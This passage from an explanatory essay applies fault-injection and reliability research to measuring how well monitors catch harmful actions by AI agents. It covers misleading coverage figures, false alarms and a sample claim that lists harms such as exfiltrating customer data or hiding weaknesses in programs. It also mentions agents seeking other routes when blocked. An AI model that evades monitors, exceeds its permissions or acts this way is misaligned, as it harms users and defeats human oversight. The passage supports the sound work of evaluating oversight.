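The same thing happened with a real safeguard, which used checksums and duplicate copies to protect data. In one test program, it raised coverage from 87.07% to 98.76%. But it also made the program run 32 times as long and use almost twice as much memory, which gave random faults about 61 times as many opportunities to occur. As a result, the number of possible faults that led to a failure rose more than fivefold. In a second program, the same safeguard cut failures by a factor of about 1,600. Coverage rose in both programs, so the increase didn't show whether the safeguard had reduced failures.

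Excluding faults that are never activated doesn't solve the problem. Schirmeier and colleagues point out that the extra steps could read the stored letters and then ignore them. Every fault in those letters would then count as activated, and coverage would again be 75%. They recommend comparing the estimated total number of failures instead:

estimated failures = number of possible faults × (failures in the sample ÷ faults in the sample)

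Testers who save time by leaving out equivalent tests can also miscalculate coverage. A flipped bit has no effect until the program reads it, so a flip at any moment between a write and the next read has the same result. One test can therefore represent all of those moments, but its result must be counted once for each of them. When Schirmeier and colleagues counted each such test only once, the unprotected program's coverage appeared to be 54% instead of 87%. Similarly, an estimate of an AI monitor's coverage in ordinary use should give more weight to a test that represents a type of session agents have every day than to one that represents a type they have once a year.

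A new monitor could have better coverage than the old one and still let more harmful actions through. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions a month and the old monitor misses 13. The new monitor refuses actions more often, but the agents then look for other routes, as some models did in replays of the 2026 incidents. They now make 1,500 attempts a month, and the monitor misses 20. Coverage has risen from 87% to 98.7%, but the number of misses has also risen, by about half.

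Schirmeier and colleagues conclude that testers should stop using coverage to compare programs. This seems right whenever a safeguard changes how many faults occur. But if two monitors read the same recorded sessions, they face the same harmful actions, so it is fair to compare the percentage each one catches. A company that compares monitors in live use should count the harmful actions that get through per month or per thousand tasks.

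### What regulators can do with a coverage factor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report treats coverage as one input to a larger risk model, which describes what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Fault injection shows how a system responds to a fault, so it helps establish what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. Engineers then put the measured coverage into diagrams of how an accident could unfold, or into a Markov model like the one for Delta-4.

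The researchers also controlled what the system was doing when they injected faults. In the reactor protection systems they studied, as much as 40% to 50% of the software existed to detect and handle faults, and that code rarely ran in normal service. They therefore used a simulated reactor to supply realistic sensor readings from ordinary operation and from accidents such as a large loss of coolant. A company could likewise test its monitor during a simulated outage or a flood of alerts, when a missed action might be especially harmful.

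Testing alone can't establish the extreme reliability that some systems, such as aircraft computers, need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

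Redundant programs don't get around this, because testers would have to show that the programs rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But suppose they fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. A test lasting a hundred years would probably not contain a single joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

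Littlewood and Strigini calculate what a failure-free record shows to someone who starts with no other knowledge of the system:

Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = T ÷ (T + t)

Here T is the number of hours the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An oversight setup that has worked for six months therefore has about an even chance of working for another six. This assumes that the agents and their work stay the same, and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

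Other evidence can justify more confidence, but usually not much more. Littlewood and Strigini apply a similar formula to a developer's track record. If a company's last five monitors all met their targets, the next one has a six in seven chance (about 86%) of doing the same. Even that estimate depends on the new monitor resembling the old ones, which is doubtful if the company has just switched to a different AI model.

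These limits rule out extreme claims about AI monitors but still allow useful tests. Showing 99.9999% coverage would take about three million independent tests without a miss, whereas a few hundred are enough to discover that a monitor misses a fifth of hidden weaknesses. A company that needs much greater safety should rely more on restricting what its agents can access.

### From the test to real use

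Every coverage claim assumes that the safeguard will do about as well in service as it did in the test. Popov and Strigini compare two extremes. In one, engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation than usual, but of the same mix and from the same directions, so the same kinds of faults occur more often. The measured coverage should then hold in service, unless the faults arrive so quickly that they overlap. In the other, engineers plant software bugs, and the test results may not even rank programs correctly.

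Tests of AI monitors are usually closer to the second extreme. Popov and Strigini complain that researchers often admit their results depend on the chosen faults and activity, but don't explain when the results should still hold or how large the error might be. They want testers to give a specific argument for each use of a result. For a monitor, the argument might be that the test cases came from the same agents and tasks as the real work, and that planted and real harmful actions leave the same traces. Coverage depends on both the agent and the monitor, so changing either weakens the argument.

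A claim also needs a false-alarm rate. Popov and Strigini note that designers of safety and security checks may deliberately accept frequent false alarms to miss less. Suppose the invented monitor flags 45 of 3,000 harmless sessions, or 1.5%. If the company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, its reviewers will receive about 150 false alarms daily. If the agents take one harmful action a day, at most about one alert in 150 will be real.

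Finally, the claim needs a time limit for detection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report recommends choosing the length of each experiment partly by how quickly the controlled process changes. If an agent can finish sending out a customer list in two minutes, a company might give the monitor one minute to flag the action and leave the other minute for stopping the agent.

The invented company could publish the following claim, provided each of its 1,200 tests used a different task:

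| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Result | Monitor version 4 flags at least 75% of each of the four kinds of harmful action below within 60 seconds, when agent version 7 takes them. |
| Fault model | The agent uses its normal permissions to delete files outside its task, use a password it wasn't given, send customer data to an outside address or hide a weakness in a program. The claim excludes other kinds of harm, faults that the agent and monitor share, and agents that seek out the hardest cases within a kind. |
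| Activation | A record separate from the monitor's own logs confirms that the agent took the harmful action in all 1,200 tests. In 64 further runs it did not, and the results leave these out. |
| Sample | The testers ran 300 tests of each kind, based on a random sample of the agents' real tasks from October 2026. The monitor's developers had seen none of the tests. |
| Misses | The monitor missed 0, 3, 12 and 60 of the 300 actions of each kind, in the order above. |
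| Bound | With 95% confidence, the miss rate for the weakest kind is below 25%. |
| False alarms | The monitor flagged 45 of 3,000 harmless sessions, or 1.5%. |
| Latency | Half of the flags came within eight seconds. Any flag after 60 seconds counts as a miss. |
| Expiry | The claim expires on 30 April 2027. It expires earlier if the company changes the agent, the monitor, their instructions, or the agent's tools or permissions, if the agents start doing a different kind of work, or if an incident reveals a kind of harm that the tests left out. |
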